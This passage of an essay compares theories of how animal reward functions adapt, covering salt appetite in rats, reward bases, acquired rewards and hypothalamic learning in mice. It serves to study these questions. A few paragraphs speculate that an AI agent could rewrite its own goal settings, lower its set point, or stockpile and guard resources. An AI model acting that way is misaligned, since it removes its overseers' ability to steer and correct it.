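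Beren Millidge, who works on computational neuroscience and machine learning, makes this point in a footnote to his essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*. He adds that reward could equally be a function of the agent's entire history so far. A reader of the essay argued further that it is almost meaningless to say a reward function has adjustable settings. For example, a gambler might play three slot machines whose odds sometimes change without warning. After each change, the gambler plays badly until experience reveals the new odds. If the odds instead stayed the same, but the machines paid out food, friendship and rest, and the gambler's needs changed without the gambler feeling it, the mistakes would be the same. A light showing the current odds would help in the first case as much as feeling hungry or tired would in the second.

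So the word "fixed" is partly a choice of description, as Balleine's experiment with sated rats suggested. People who chose different descriptions would expect the same behaviour from the animal, so no experiment could decide between the descriptions.

The same device also works for open-ended learning. If h were a list of everything an animal had come to like, a rat that grew to love flashes of light for their own sake would still have a fixed reward function. The number of possible states of h therefore matters, as it did for Byrnes's two kinds of plasticity, and so does how long h retains information about the past. An energy gauge with a hundred levels has a hundred states, while a list of a hundred things that the agent may or may not like has about 10³⁰. Hunger depends little on yesterday's meals, but a lasting rise in salt appetite after repeated shortages requires a longer memory.

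What can change h matters just as much. Digestion changes the energy level as a side effect of eating, and an experimenter can change it with an injection. Suppose an agent could also change its own set point. At an energy level of 80, lowering the set point from 100 to 80 would cut the drive from 20 to 0 and earn a reward of 20, as much as two meals. The reward formula would stay the same, so a reward function that is fixed in this larger sense does not prevent this. Keramati and Gutkin rule it out by treating the set point as a constant that no action can affect.

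The equation also doesn't specify how an agent finds out what R yields in a bodily state it has never been in. A learner that knows reward only from experience would have to try things in that state, but an experiment on salt suggests that rats sometimes don't need to.

### A cue that had only ever meant disgust

Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they almost never run short of it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* recommends salt appetite for experiments because researchers can use it to put an animal in a state of need that the animal has not known before.

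Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever, paired with a particular sound, always came before a squirt of salt solution through a tube into the rat's mouth. The solution was 9 per cent salt, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

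After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium loss. The next day they showed the rats the levers again, at first without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. They pushed the lever down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. The sugar lever attracted them as much as before, and they still ignored the third lever.

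Later that day the researchers gave the rats the salt solution again. The rats licked and protruded their tongues, as rats do for pleasant tastes, about 40 times as much as on any previous day. After several days, with their sodium back to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

Ordinary temporal difference learning cannot produce this result. It would store a single negative value for the salt lever and correct it only after the rat had tasted salt and found it good. Adding the body's state as an input is not enough, because the rats had no experience of the lever, or of strong salt, in the depleted state. The model would have to extrapolate from the normal state, and would probably predict that the lever was still unpleasant.

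The experiment also shows which part of the reward formula from the first section had to change. Raising the volume, g, would have made the salt taste worse. Shifting the baseline, b, would have altered the response to the other two levers as well. The entry for salt must therefore have changed sign. Recordings from dopamine neurons are consistent with this. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's approach to such responses.

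A built-in rule can therefore turn a punishment into a reward, not just make a reward larger or smaller. But the adjustment is still preset, because learning linked the lever to salt but apparently did not create the rule that salt is good when the body lacks it.

### How the rats could have known

Robinson and Berridge think the lever evoked a memory of the taste itself, with no fixed value attached, and that the brain then valued the memory according to the body's current state. In support of this, over 80 per cent of the depleted rats made facial movements of pleasure while the lever was out and their mouths were empty.

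Millidge prefers an explanation that needs no picture of what comes next. In the model of Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, the brain divides reward into types such as food, water and salt, each of which they call a reward basis. It learns a separate value function for each type, using the ordinary error rule. To choose what to do, it multiplies each value by the animal's current need and adds up the results:

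V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

If the salt lever predicts 10 units of salt and the weight on salt is normally −1, the lever's value is −10. When sodium runs out, the body changes the weight to +1, and the value becomes +10 at once, though the learned prediction is still 10 units. The sugar lever has its own weight and keeps its value. The model reproduces the rats' behaviour, but only because Millidge and colleagues assume that rats are born with a separate channel for salt.

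In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, the method performs about as well as a rival that records how often each square leads to every other, but it stores 108 numbers instead of 1,296. The method also has some support from real neurons. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that saw signals for either juice or banana. Seven of the neurons responded differently depending on the type of reward, which would be unexpected if dopamine carried a single error for all kinds of reward. But most of the neurons seemed to carry a mixture of errors, and all the data came from one animal.

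Byrnes has given two versions of a third explanation. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which he has since withdrawn, he proposed that an inborn circuit rewards the cortex for imagining the taste of salt when the body is short of it. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he suggests that a Thought Assessor learns to predict the taste of salt and sends the same prediction whatever the state of the body. The hypothalamus or brainstem then responds to that prediction with a negative signal if the rat has enough salt and a positive one if it is short of it.

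Byrnes's account is close to Millidge's model, since both combine a learned forecast of salt with a built-in weight. The main difference is how far ahead the forecast reaches. Byrnes thinks that forecasts of particular bodily events reach only seconds ahead, while the general forecast of reward reaches much further. In Millidge's model, values can spread back through a long chain of actions, as in ordinary temporal difference learning.

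Experiments in which rats have to work for the outcome favour Byrnes on this point. In one he describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with both devices disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. If rats had a separate value for water and could reweight it instantly, they should have favoured the lever.

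Another of his examples, from 1983, used salt. The rats' cage had one door leading to salt water and another leading to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest, the doors were swapped. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. The rats pressed the lever more when they needed salt, whichever door it had opened before. Byrnes infers that the rats had come to associate the cage itself with salt, which made them generally excited, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing for an excited rat to do. Millidge's model could fit this result if it forecast salt only a few seconds ahead, but it would then be hard to distinguish from Byrnes's.

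Millidge's best argument against explanations based on imagined outcomes is that insects, which have no cortex to plan with, also adjust their behaviour to their needs. In fruit flies, different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water and courtship, much as his model requires. But hunger and thirst are an easier test than a need the animal has never felt, because they are familiar to most animals and an insect could have learned what to do about them.

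Byrnes also notes that the salt result would be much less remarkable if the rats had already learned that salt is good when they lack it. They may have run slightly short of salt now and then while growing up, and their ordinary feed may have tasted slightly salty. They could then have applied what they learned to a much stronger solution. Byrnes thinks this is less likely than an inborn rule, but does not rule it out.

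### Steering an agent through its needs

Millidge thinks these findings matter well beyond rats. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, he uses "hedonic loop" to mean the cycle in which an animal feels a need, pursues something, gets it and stops wanting it. When the reward function changes, a policy trained by an ordinary learning algorithm usually needs retraining, but animals change what they want many times a day and still behave sensibly. Millidge concludes that there must be learning algorithms whose goals an outside system can adjust while they run. He also thinks they must be simple, because hedonic loops are much older than the cortex.

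In an animal, the outside system is mostly the hypothalamus, a small structure that directs a much larger brain. An AI designer could replace it with a different controller. This controller could correct a badly specified reward, limit how hard the agent pursues any one goal, or stop the agent from acting when it is very unsure what its reward should be. It would do this by changing the weights on the reward bases, which changes the agent's values immediately.

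Millidge also draws on Emo Todorov's work on a special class of problems in which the best policy for a blend of rewards is a blend of the best policies for each. He suspects that large neural networks are close enough to this class for the method to work on them, though he calls the evidence at large scale speculative. One reader objected that a driver who wants partly to turn left and partly to turn right should not steer between the two. This is a serious problem for blending actions, but less so for reward bases, which blend values and then choose one action. A different weakness of reward bases is that each value function predicts what will follow if the agent goes on behaving as it did during learning. After a large change in the weights, the agent may need to behave quite differently, and the old predictions may then be inaccurate.

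A set point might also make an agent safer by giving it a point at which to stop. Someone who wants enough food has less reason to seize farms than someone who wants as much as possible. But Keramati and Gutkin's agent maximises its reward over the whole future, and any later shortage would reduce that reward. It could therefore have good reason to build up a large store, or to guard its supply against others, even when its energy is exactly at 100.

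The comparison with the hypothalamus also has limits. Millidge points out that mammals follow their bodily needs very reliably and their moral ideals much less so, which he attributes to the lack of direct drives for morality. The hypothalamus can measure sodium in the blood, but a designer who wanted to regulate an AI system's honesty in the same way would first need an equally reliable measure of honesty.

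### Whether the agent would leave its controls alone

In a footnote, Millidge says he thinks it likely that, given the means, "a lot of people would remove their homeostatic control loops" to have pleasure that never wore off. He also mentions the story, which may be untrue, that Romans made themselves vomit at banquets to keep eating. This concession weakens his argument considerably. Hunger controls people who cannot easily alter their hypothalamus, so its success does not show that they would accept its control if they could. A capable AI system might be able to read and change the numbers that set its own goals. Another reader of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* made a related objection, that being able to give an agent a new goal is useful only while one controls the agent.

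The footnote does not refute the narrower claim that an agent can learn a great deal and still have goals that something else adjusts. The salt experiment supports that claim, since two injections reversed what the rats wanted. But the rats did not know that anyone was doing this to them and could not prevent it.

Byrnes raises a different doubt, about whether AI systems should have homeostatic drives at all. His example is a robot that wants to recharge as an end in itself whenever its battery runs low. He expects robots to become dangerously powerful at some point, and would not want them to have any basic motive beyond something like doing what their supervisor wants or acting ethically. A robot with only those motives would still recharge, but only because it cannot do its job with a flat battery. He objects to drives that serve the machine itself, which leaves open whether a designer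 could use the same adjustable weights for goals that serve people.

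## The view that rewards themselves are acquired by experience

A change in the body's needs can make salt taste delicious instead of disgusting, but it cannot make a flash of light worth having for its own sake. Francesco Rigoli, a psychologist in London, argues that learning can do this, and that people and animals come to value new things for their own sake by encountering them together with a reward or by watching others seek them.

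Theories of decision-making usually leave out such learning. For example, Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield suggest in *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019) that animals compare their current internal state with a desired one and value whatever reduces the difference. Rigoli lists them among theorists who typically assume that evolution has determined which things are worth wanting in themselves.

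Computer scientists use "reward function" for the source of the signal an agent learns from, whereas Rigoli uses it for the numbers the brain gives to possible outcomes when making a choice. He pictures a decision as a tree of actions and outcomes. Only outcomes that are ends in themselves get a number other than 0, so a fridge might get 0 and the chocolate inside it 10. The brain uses these numbers to plan but need not learn from them. Much of the dispute about acquired rewards stems from this difference between the two definitions.

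### Working for a light

If a light comes on before every meal, a rat will later press a lever to switch on the light, even when no food follows. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*. This alone does little to show that the light has become rewarding in itself, because the rat may be pressing in the hope of food. To test that, an experimenter has to make the food worthless to the rat before offering the lever.

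In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) paired a visual cue with sugar water, then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them ill. They then offered the rats a lever that produced only the cue. Rats that valued the cue only as a means of getting sugar water would have had no reason to press the lever, but the rats pressed it anyway. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself.

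In *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007) ran a similar test on 11 rats. Over two to three weeks, the rats learned that a light or sound came with flavoured sugar pellets. One group then ate the pellets in their home cages and was immediately injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other group had the same injections but ate the pellets on different days. After two or three sessions, the first group refused the pellets. The researchers then took away the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One turned on the food cue for one second, and the other turned on a cue that did not signal food. The rats worked more for the food cue, and the illness made no detectable difference.

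Eleven rats are too few to show that the illness had no effect, and the preference for the food cue was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). But a second experiment gave the same result in 12 more rats with intact brains. It also included 12 rats in which the researchers had damaged the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps animals connect cues with outcomes. These rats showed no preference for the food cue.

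Burke and colleagues also created a cue that signalled a flavour and little else. They used two kinds of pellet that rats like equally, such as banana and grape. One light predicted banana and another predicted grape. The researchers then added a new sound to each light and gave banana pellets after both combinations. The sound added to the banana light gave the rats no new information, because they already expected banana. The sound added to the grape light signalled a change of flavour, but not better food than they expected. Five rats worked harder for this second sound than for the first, and about as hard as they did for a fully trained light.

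In a 2008 companion study from the same laboratory, rats did not work at all for the flavour sound after the researchers made the food worthless. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, did not work for the sound either, but they still worked normally for an ordinary food cue. Rigoli concludes that this region connects a cue with a particular food and does not hold the cue's own value. Some researchers suspect that the basolateral amygdala creates that value, but nobody has tested this directly.

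A cue can therefore attract a rat in two ways:

pull = w × F + k

where F is what the food is worth now, w is how strongly the cue brings that food to mind, and k is the cue's own value. If w is 0.5, F is 10 and k is 4, the pull is 9. Illness that cuts F to 0 leaves a pull of 4. For the flavour sound k is close to 0, so illness leaves nothing. By this reasoning, illness should at least weaken the pull of an ordinary cue. Burke and colleagues found no sign of that, perhaps because they tested so few rats.

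### A new reward or an old prediction

The experiments are good evidence that k exists, but they do not show whether it is a reward or a prediction. Temporal difference learning can explain k without any change in reward, because an unexpected cue produces a positive error before any reward arrives, as the bell did before the juice. If training has given the light a learned value of 8, the first press that turns it on produces an error of about 8, so the rat learns to press. The illness did not lower the light's value because Burke's rats became ill in the home cage, where they had pellets but no light. On this reading, the rat is acting on an out-of-date prediction, as Balleine's sated rats did when they pressed for food they no longer wanted.

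Animals often act on old values in this way. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that learned to press a lever for food before experimenters paired the food with illness. While the lever delivered nothing, these rats pressed it as often as rats whose food had not been paired with illness, but they visited the food tray less. Once pressing delivered food again, they pressed less, unless they had received a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. It would be odd to conclude that the rats had come to value pressing for its own sake. The comparison is not exact, because Burke's rats learned to press only after the food had lost its value, so they had no old habit of pressing and the old value belonged to the cue.

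Rigoli accepts most of this account. He calls the light's stored number a *cached value* and says that ordinary error-driven learning creates it. He thinks this number then enters the reward function when the rat makes a choice. He considers the objection that a cached value cannot, by definition, be part of a reward function, but finds it too strict because anyone who thinks reward functions can be learned has to allow cached values in them. This is a fair reply if the reward function is the set of numbers used in planning. But if the reward function is the source of the learning signal, the experiments do not show that learning changed it. They show that rats can treat a light as an end in itself when they choose, but a rat with a fixed source of reward and an out-of-date prediction would do the same.

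Robert Rescorla's work on longer chains of cues, which Rigoli also cites, can be read in the same two ways. Rats first learned that a light predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the light, with no food in the second stage. After Rescorla made the food worthless, the rats stopped responding to the light but went on responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that the tone's value had become fully independent of food. Someone who thinks rewards are fixed would say that the tone had never come with food, so it could not remind the rats that the food was now bad.

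Rigoli's account also covers cues that signal an absence. Rats prefer options that produce a cue meaning "no shock", and pigeons seem to avoid a cue meaning "no food". He suggests that a cue's acquired value may depend on the prediction error when it appeared, so a safety signal would become good because it was better than the animal expected. This explanation is neat, but it makes acquired rewards look even more like learned values.

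Evolution might favour animals that come to value a few useful things as ends in themselves, because this saves a great deal of planning. A chess player cannot search every line of play to the end of the game, and a hunter faces a problem at least as complicated. Rigoli's standard example of a means that becomes an end is money, which leads to food, shelter and much else. He admits that nobody has shown how an abstract aim such as generosity could become an end in this way. He suggests that the brain identifies what several concrete rewards have in common, so a person who has learned to enjoy religious services and traditional clothes might come to value tradition.

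### When a liked taste turns disgusting

The illness in these experiments works by creating a *conditioned taste aversion*. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, used it to study thirsty rats that had to perform a sequence of actions. They treat the aversion as a change in the food's value to the animal, which the animal learns by eating the food. Pairing a food with illness once can be enough to create the aversion. A rat that licked its lips at the taste of sugar before the pairing may gape at it afterwards, as it would at a bitter taste.

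This could be a change in the reward itself or in what the rat expects to follow. It seems to be a change in reward, because the rat is reacting to the taste in its mouth and not to a distant cue, but an expectation could produce the same behavior. Suppose that sugar still yields a reward of 10 and that the rat now expects an illness worth −30. The sugar is then worth 10 − 30 = −20 to the rat, although the reward for sugar has not changed. The rat would avoid sugar just as firmly if the sickness had instead lowered the entry for sugar in the reward function to −20. The rat's facial expression doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a face can evidently express a prediction: Robinson and Berridge's salt-starved rats made pleased faces at a lever while their mouths were empty.

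An experimenter could silence the cells that store the memory of illness while the rat tastes sugar. If the rat still found the sugar disgusting, the sickness must have changed something else, perhaps nearer the source of reward. If the rat liked it again, the simplest explanation would be that the sugar's reward had stayed the same and the rat had only learned to predict illness. But that result would be ambiguous if the memory cells help to compute the reward, as Thought Assessors can on Byrnes's account. Rats usually come to accept the taste again after enough safe meals, which fits the idea that they had learned a prediction and then corrected it, but an inborn rule could also reverse a change in the reward once the food proved harmless.

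Taste aversion gives only limited support to Rigoli's claim that something neutral can become an end in itself, because it changes how an animal values food, which already mattered to the animal.

### Wanting what other people want

Rigoli's second route, *imitative incentive learning*, needs no pairing with a reward. A person infers someone else's goal and adopts it. In Albert Bandura's 1961 experiment, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it later, although nobody had rewarded the adult. Some of this may be automatic copying, and some may come from a wish to bond with the adult. Rigoli doubts that either explains why some children copy the adult's goal instead of the movements, and do so when no one else is there.

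Rigoli acknowledges that there is little unambiguous evidence for his proposal. In one experiment, people chose between small rewards soon and larger ones later, then made the same choices for a partner whose preferences they learned from feedback. Afterwards, their own choices moved towards the partner's, but the feedback may have felt like approval, which is itself a reward. A later experiment removed the feedback and let people watch a partner choose between two pictures. Both pictures could pay money, so the watchers may have concluded that the partner knew which one paid better. Rigoli also describes an experiment in which reading about somebody trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it, which is, if anything, evidence against his proposal.

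In the experiment Rigoli finds most convincing, children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched others receive discs, without seeing what those others were doing. When the experimenters tested the first group again, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves, because the children had never known them to lead to anything else.

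That conclusion seems too strong. A child who sees other children collecting discs might reasonably guess that adults approve of those who have them, or that the discs will turn out to be useful. The experiment rules out a direct pairing with reward, but not an expectation of reward. A better test would continue until the children had learned that the discs brought neither prizes nor praise.

### A caregiver who leaves

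Children keep doing many things that their parents once had to encourage with praise. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a computer model of how this could happen. Their agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. It receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the green square, since moving now brings only penalties.

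The second version of the agent has an extra network that learns to predict the caregiver's rewards. Its total reward is

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ comes from the environment, Rₛ from the caregiver and Rᵢ from the network. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so the network takes over when the caregiver leaves. This agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

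The internal reward also let the agent go on learning. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle and then put them in grids with five. Agents that kept learning from their internal reward did significantly better there than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still had a caregiver. This is probably because the reward network only has to recognise a good step, which is easier than finding a whole route.

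In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square, which the player could do only if the agent moved a boulder out of the way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver had gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow people feel when they help someone. They also note that a parent would more naturally praise the child for moving the boulder, and a simple learner would then mistake moving boulders for the goal.

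An internal reward can also be wrong. When the researchers trained the network on only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent received more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often. It had learned to go round in loops because the faulty network gave them high scores.

These agents have a fully acquired reward, because they learn from a signal whose content came from experience. But that reward lasts only because the network trains solely on rewards from the time when the caregiver was present. If it kept training and counted the caregiver's absence as a reward of zero, it would gradually learn that the green square was worth nothing, and the agent would stop going there. The simulations show what a learner can do if its internal reward stops updating, but they don't show whether a child's brain works like that, which is the assumption most in doubt.

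### Whether experience corrects the mistake

Byrnes thinks experience usually corrects a value that has stopped predicting reward. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he argues that a desire lasts only if it matches a lasting pattern in the reward function, because the brain keeps learning from reward into adulthood. He developed the argument in a dispute with Beren Millidge about why people care how others feel.

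In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge argues that because no animal can experience the reward of every possible situation, the brain learns to predict the rewards of new situations from their resemblance to old ones. On this theory, the brain represents other people's pain much like its own, because keeping separate concepts for itself and for others would require at least twice the storage and twice the data. The predictor therefore reacts to another person's pain somewhat as it does to its own. Even a creature with entirely selfish rewards would then start out with some empathy, because of this error in generalising.

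The theory predicts that people will empathise more with those who resemble them, and that empathy will be widespread among mammals. Both seem to be true. Rats, for instance, will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. But the usual explanation, that concern for relatives and companions evolved, makes much the same predictions, so these facts do not favour Millidge's explanation over it.

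Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) by comparing tofu and feta. A child who likes tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time because the two look alike. After the first bite, the child can tell them apart, and its opinion of one no longer affects its opinion of the other. Watching a friend eat tofu also differs from eating it, since the watcher stays hungry. Byrnes argues that if a brain can learn to separate two white foods, it can learn to separate its own meals from other people's.

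He had made the same objection under Millidge's essay, with chocolate as the example. Suppose the predictor expects a reward when somebody else eats chocolate. No reward arrives, and each negative prediction error lowers the expectation. Adults have watched others eat, laugh and suffer thousands of times, so if the expectation were a simple error of generalisation, it should have vanished long ago. This strong objection applies to any acquired reward that is really a prediction.

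Millidge answered that people do lose a good deal of empathy with age and repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy lasts, another part of the brain detects the predictor's response and delivers a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The prediction would then come true, so there would be no error to correct. This changes the theory considerably, because the resemblance between self and others would produce the initial response, but an additional mechanism, which Millidge thinks could be inborn or learned, would be needed to make empathy last.

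The brain might also prevent the correction by withholding the error signal, which is the explanation Byrnes preferred in that exchange. He suggested that the brain does this when it detects that a thought is a simulation of somebody else's feelings. A predictor that receives no errors keeps its old value indefinitely, like the network in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent. Byrnes did not know how such a detector would work, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence that it exists.

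The brain may just be slow to correct some reactions. A person who sees a stranger punched in the stomach may tense up, although no blow is coming. Byrnes points out that needless tensing does almost no harm, so the brain does well to accept 50 false alarms to be ready for one real punch, and should learn little from each false alarm. He thinks this explains reflexes better than motives, because the brain uses far more neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad than to decide whether to flinch.

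Byrnes's own theory also needs something to protect learned assessments from correction. He imagines a person who sees a large spider and closes their eyes. If an inborn circuit punished only the sight of a spider, the brain would learn that closing the eyes removes the danger. On his account, Thought Assessors feed into the reward computation, so merely thinking of the unseen spider can bring real punishment. But if the assessor learns from what the inborn circuit detects, it should also learn that the circuit detects no spider when the eyes are shut, so something must stop or slow that learning. Byrnes is closer to Rigoli here than their language suggests, since both allow learning to affect what a person finds rewarding.

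The dispute extends to morals. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, suggested that people learn that harming others rarely benefits them. They come to hold this as a moral principle, he argued, and keep it when circumstances change. Byrnes answered that wearing comfortable shoes is also usually a good idea, but nobody thinks wearing tight shoes is immoral. He had earlier told another reader that people drop many childhood habits as soon as their situation changes. For example, he never drove as a child because it was illegal, but started without hesitation when he was old enough. He concludes that moral rules last because people have an inborn drive to follow the norms of those they admire. Barnett agreed that only some useful habits become principles, and guessed that they are the ones people learn in moral terms.

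If Byrnes is right, a grown child who stays honest after leaving home may still be getting a reward from imagining what an admired person would say. That would explain the behaviour that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner attribute to an internal reward, without assuming that the child has come to value anything new for its own sake.

### How long an acquired reward lasts

The two readings predict different outcomes if primary reward never follows the cue again. Suppose the cue is a light that is initially worth 10 to a rat, and the rat updates its predictions slowly, with a learning rate of 0.05.

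| Times the light appears without food | Value if it only predicts food | Value if it is a lasting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 10 |

Ten appearances of the cue would hardly distinguish a lasting reward from one that fades, so a short test is weak evidence for either. In Burke and colleagues' second experiment, the undamaged rats' preference for the food cue grew over three days without food, but this is not clear evidence of a lasting reward. The researchers measured preference as a proportion of all responses, so it could grow while the rats lost interest in both cues, if they lost interest in the other cue faster. The rats were also still learning which response produced which cue.

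Older research favours the view that animals work for a cue because it predicts an innate reward. Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a cue when it keeps appearing without any innate reward, a process called extinction. He adds that extinction may hide a cue's value without erasing it. A response that has faded in one chamber can come back in another, or after a rest. Nobody has studied systematically whether acquired rewards return in this way. Even if they did, it would not prove Rigoli's case that the cue itself becomes rewarding, because the animal might have learned only that the cue didn't predict reward in that chamber.

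Human examples are even harder to interpret. Rigoli cites evidence that people form their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them, which hints that acquired rewards can be durable. But honest people keep receiving trust and approval, and money keeps buying food, so a learned prediction that honesty or money leads to other rewards could last just as long as an acquired reward.

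A decisive experiment would have to remove every such benefit. Researchers could train rats to associate a light with food, make the food worthless to them, and then show them the light hundreds of times in many different places with nothing after it. They would then test whether the rats would learn a new action to turn on the light. The rats should learn it only if the light had become a reward itself, rather than just a prediction of food. A control group that had the same training but didn't see the light again until the test would show how much of its effect had faded through time alone.

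Filial imprinting comes close to a lasting acquired reward. A newly hatched duckling will follow the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother but can be a person, and it may stay attached long afterwards. Byrnes mentions imprinting as a real case in which the brain learns during a limited period and then stops, but he denies that ordinary desires work this way. Evolution also seems to have prepared the duckling for only this one attachment, though almost any moving object can become its target. Rigoli's view requires a broader kind of learning, in which the brain can keep acquiring new ends throughout life and retain them after the rewards that created them are gone.

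## Does experience rewire the circuits for innate drives?

The views first differ on the hypothalamus. Byrnes expects it to change only through preset adjustments, which the second view takes to be common. Rigoli's view does not require the hypothalamus to learn, because a light or a banknote could acquire its value in the striatum or cortex. But if the hypothalamus could learn to reward arbitrary things, the other two views would both have to be revised.

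*AMPA Receptor Function in Hypothalamic Synapses* (Royo, Aznar Escolano and colleagues, 2022) notes that neuroscientists have studied the plasticity of excitatory connections far less in the hypothalamus than in the hippocampus. So the lack of reports of open-ended learning in the hypothalamus is only weak evidence that none occurs.

Most of the detailed experiments concern fighting and mating in mice, and they focus on the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl), a small group of cells. Silencing the VMHvl stops males from attacking each other, and activating it with light makes them attack females and even inanimate objects (Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues, 2017, *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*). Activating a subset of these cells with a drug promotes aggression even in castrated males and in males with a defective sense of smell. These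 results make the VMHvl a strong candidate for a circuit that houses an inborn drive.

### Telling males from females

Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, imaged VMHvl cells with miniature microscopes mounted on the heads of male mice. The mice had never mated and had lived alone for at least four weeks. On each of three days, every mouse met five females and five males in its own cage, one at a time, for two or three minutes each.

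On the first day, many cells responded to both sexes. By the third day, males and females activated largely different cells, and the correlation between the two patterns had fallen almost to zero. A computer program could then identify the visitor's sex from the activity within three seconds, with almost no errors. The patterns stayed separate for months, even though the mice lived alone afterwards. These results come from five mice. Two others never developed separate patterns, and neither of them mounted or fought.

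Smelling the visitors was not enough to separate the patterns. When the researchers held each visitor by the tail, so that the resident could sniff it but not mount or attack it, the patterns in three mice still overlapped after three days. Two of those mice later met visitors freely, and their patterns separated. In another test, half an hour with a female produced separate patterns a day later in two mice, while half an hour with a male did not in two other mice. Time with a female also changed behaviour, as all four males that had spent half an hour with one attacked a male the next day, but none of eight males without that experience did.

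This seems to conflict with Byrnes's argument that the genome cannot wire an inborn reaction to cells whose responses depend on experience. These cells are in the middle of an inborn circuit, yet their preferences emerged only with experience. Remedios and colleagues tracked 455 cells over the three days. Of the cells that ended up preferring one sex, a quarter had at first responded to both, almost half had responded to neither, and a tenth had switched from one sex to the other.

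Whether this is open-ended learning depends on whether one counts the possible arrangements of cells or the distinctions the circuit could come to make. If each of 100 cells could come to prefer either sex, there would be about 10³⁰ possible arrangements, but nearly all of them would let the mouse tell males from females. The distinctions are what matter for a drive, and every mouse that changed ended up with the same one. This suggests that sexual experience triggers a preset adjustment that every male of the species needs.

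The experiment could hardly have shown anything else, though, because the mice met only two kinds of visitor. A better test would give the visitors arbitrary scents, such as lemon and almond, and let the residents mate only with females that smelled of lemon. If VMHvl cells came to respond differently to visitors with different scents, in a way that depended on the mice's training, that would be evidence against the preset explanation.

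It is also uncertain where the change occurs. Remedios and colleagues could not rule out that the signals had already changed before reaching the VMHvl. They suggest that the circuits after the VMHvl may be hard-wired, and that sexual experience directs innate behaviours towards the right targets. On this reading, the mouse learns whom to mount and whom to attack, but its drives stay the same. The recordings cannot show whether the drives changed, because they measured how cells responded to other mice, not how rewarding the resident mouse found them.

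### Learning to work for a fight

Male mice will work for the chance to attack. In an experiment from Hashikawa and colleagues' laboratory, a mouse could poke its nose into either of two holes. One hole brought a weaker male, which the mouse could attack for a few seconds, and the other did nothing. Of 76 males, 43 learned to favour the first hole. They poked less if a barrier prevented them from attacking, or if the opponent was not a habitual loser, so they apparently wanted a fight they could win.

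Early in training, the VMHvl became active when the opponent arrived but responded little to the poke. Once the mice had learned the task, activity rose before and during the poke as well. When poking no longer brought an opponent, both the poking and the activity that came with it declined over two days.

No inborn circuit could connect a hole in a panel with fighting, so some open-ended learning must have produced this result. That learning may well have happened outside the hypothalamus. The change resembles the shift of the dopamine response from the juice to the bell, and it faded as a prediction does when the predicted event stops happening. If cells in the striatum or amygdala had learned that a poke leads to a fight, and sent that prediction to the VMHvl, the recordings would look the same. Byrnes's Thought Assessors are supposed to work this way. Nobody has identified the source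 of the signal, but it was probably not the smell of an opponent, because activity in the olfactory bulb fell at the poke. To show that the VMHvl had stored the association, researchers would need to find the altered connections there and reverse them.

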